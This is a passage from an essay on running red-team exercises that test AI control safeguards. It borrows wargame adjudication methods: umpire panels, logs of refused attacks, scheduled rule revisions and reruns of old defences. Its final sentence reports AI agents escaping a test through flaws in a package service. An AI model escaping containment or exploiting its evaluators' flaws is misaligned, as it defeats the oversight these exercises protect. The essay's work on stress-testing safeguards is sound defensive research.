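| Revise the rules after the exercise | Guidance from Yanoschik |
| Fix the date for revision, and rerun an old safeguard under the new rules | New proposal |

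In **free exploration**, the red team can propose any attack it can explain, even one the software cannot run. At least three umpires score the attack and write down their reasons. Epstein reports that Mouat has everyone reveal their estimates at the same time, so that nobody can copy a senior colleague, and takes the median in groups of fewer than about twenty, because one extreme estimate can shift an average a lot. The calculation above used averages, so it is only a rough guide to a panel that uses medians.

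Some attacks must stay forbidden because they would harm people outside the exercise. The organisers can still run these against an isolated copy of the system or ask the umpires for an estimate. Exploration can end when a new red team working without the earlier results finds nothing worse than the attacks already on the list. This practical stopping rule is also a new proposal, and a third team might still find something worse.

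Before comparing safeguards, the organisers fix what Red may do, how many attempts it gets and how each outcome will be scored. Red should then be free to choose the best permitted attack against each safeguard. If every safeguard faced the same published list of attacks, developers could prepare for that list alone, much as guards in mock attacks on US nuclear plants left their posts once they had counted the expected number of attackers.

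Burns and colleagues also describe a comparison of this kind made by students at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Two Blue teams played at the same time, one with a new undersea system and one without.

The Ministry of Defence recommends rotating adjudicators between games to reduce the risk of false lessons. When two safeguards are being compared, however, the same panel should score both. If a lenient panel scores one and a strict panel scores the other, the difference in the results may come entirely from the panels. A new panel should take over for the next comparison.

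Downes-Martin and colleagues advise against letting the sponsor, or anyone else with a major stake in the result, adjudicate or play Blue. They suggest that these people play Red instead. In a control exercise, the safeguard's designers would then try to break it.

In the army experiment, a player who thought the simulation had gone wrong filled in a slip with the time, the units involved and the change requested. A team from the control cell investigated, and a full-time recorder logged every request and decision. In one entry, an attack helicopter crashed because its operator was away from the controls after a tornado warning, and the staff restored it 22 minutes later.

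The team included a representative of each side, and an incident at an earlier experiment shows why. A Blue player asked the staff to bring back 15 soldiers because an enemy had "appeared out of nowhere" and started shooting. The Red players explained that their man had spent about four hours creeping into position unseen. A control cell that listened only to Blue might have erased a successful attack, thinking it was correcting an error.

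Yanoschik insists that nobody may use an override to influence the findings. Yet he also lets the experiment's director revive an enemy unit that lost a fair fight, if the exercise needs it to continue. The log makes this tolerable. If Blue destroys ten tanks, and then destroys four of them again after the staff revive them, the computer may count fourteen kills. An analyst with the log can see that there were only ten tanks and that Blue won the first fight.

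The army's log worked less well in practice than intended. Many slips were incomplete or made no sense to the reader. As players learned who made the decisions, they skipped the slips and argued with the control cell in person. The staff also had no way to tell every site about a decision, so a pilot might still have believed the enemy's air defences were gone after the staff had restored them.

For a control exercise, each log entry should also record in which of the four ways the attack disappeared, because each needs a different response. The organisers can run a forbidden attack separately, ask umpires to estimate the result of one that the software cannot represent, score an unscored one before the exercise closes, and publish both results for one they overruled. If they can do none of this, they should report the attack as untested. In the invented example, the result for defence A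 would then be "at least 10 per cent, with one attack untested". The log would also contain much of what Epstein asks for in his adjudication statement.

**Reopening the rules.** Yanoschik allows no change during an experiment unless the director, the sponsor, the lead analyst and everyone affected have discussed it. Other changes wait for the next experiment. This protects the comparison, but without a deadline a bad exclusion could last for years. The organisers should set a date in advance for reviewing every refused move in the log, and then either admit each one or record a new reason for excluding it. They should do this sooner if somebody carries out one of the refused attacks for real.

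Teams that change the rules also need to rerun at least one old safeguard under the new ones. Suppose defence A scored 10 per cent last year, where lower is better, under rules that excluded the third attack. This year the rules include that attack, and a new defence, C, scores 20 per cent. Readers comparing the two scores would conclude that protection had become worse. Rerunning defence A would give 60 per cent, which shows that C is a large improvement.

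### Cost, comparability and tricks

The obvious complaint is that all this costs too much. Downes-Martin and colleagues proposed 29 remedies, including an independent review board, an outside archive that records every change to the data, and monitors who watch the game staff. They expected this complaint and reply that the cost has to be weighed against the importance of the game. This is true but doesn't help an organiser with a small budget decide where to start.

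The log is probably the best place to start. Yanoschik's adjudication team had six roles, equal to about 1 per cent of the people in his experiment. A control exercise with ten staff could not spare six, but its software can record most moves, and one person from outside the team could review the refusals. Using panels only for what software cannot score, as Epstein suggests, would also save money.

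Independent review costs more, but a developer testing its own safeguards has particular reason to pay for it. Downes-Martin and colleagues cite three conditions present in nearly all known cases of scientific fraud: the researchers thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody in their field expected an experiment to repeat exactly. All three could easily apply to a team with a product to release. As the group points out, these are only risk factors, not proof of cheating.

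Free exploration also makes results hard to compare. Zwarts traces this trade-off between repeatability and realism back to RAND's arguments over war games in the 1950s. The two stages avoid most of this problem because the organisers draw comparisons only from the second. Each time they revise the rules, however, they can compare earlier safeguards with new ones only if they retest the earlier ones under the new rules. Never revising the rules would be worse, because the organisers in the invented example could then compare A and B perfectly every year and still choose the wrong one each time.

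The hardest objection concerns attacks that work only because of a flaw in the simulation. Weuve and colleagues tell of a naval officer who played NAVTAG, a computer game that the US Navy once used for training. He kept his radars off so that the enemy could not detect them. When the computer switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns, he knew that missiles were on their way, so he turned on the radars and shot at them. No real ship gets such a warning. (The navy's last posting for him before he retired was to the Naval War College's war gaming department.)

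A rule against "unrealistic" tricks would stop this officer, but it would also give the control cell an excuse to refuse any attack it disliked. It is safer to let the attack run, log it, and repeat it after removing the suspected flaw from the game. In NAVTAG, the staff could have repeated the attack with every turn the same length. If the officer had then lost his ships, his earlier success would have been evidence of a fault in the game and should not have counted for or against the ship's defences. If he had still won, the tactic would have deserved further study.

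If the red team spends an attempt on a flaw in the exercise software, it should get that attempt back, so that the flaw does not use up its chances to find a real weakness. The organisers also need to check whether the flaw exists outside the exercise before they dismiss it. The flaws in the package service that let OpenAI's agents out of their test also existed outside that test.
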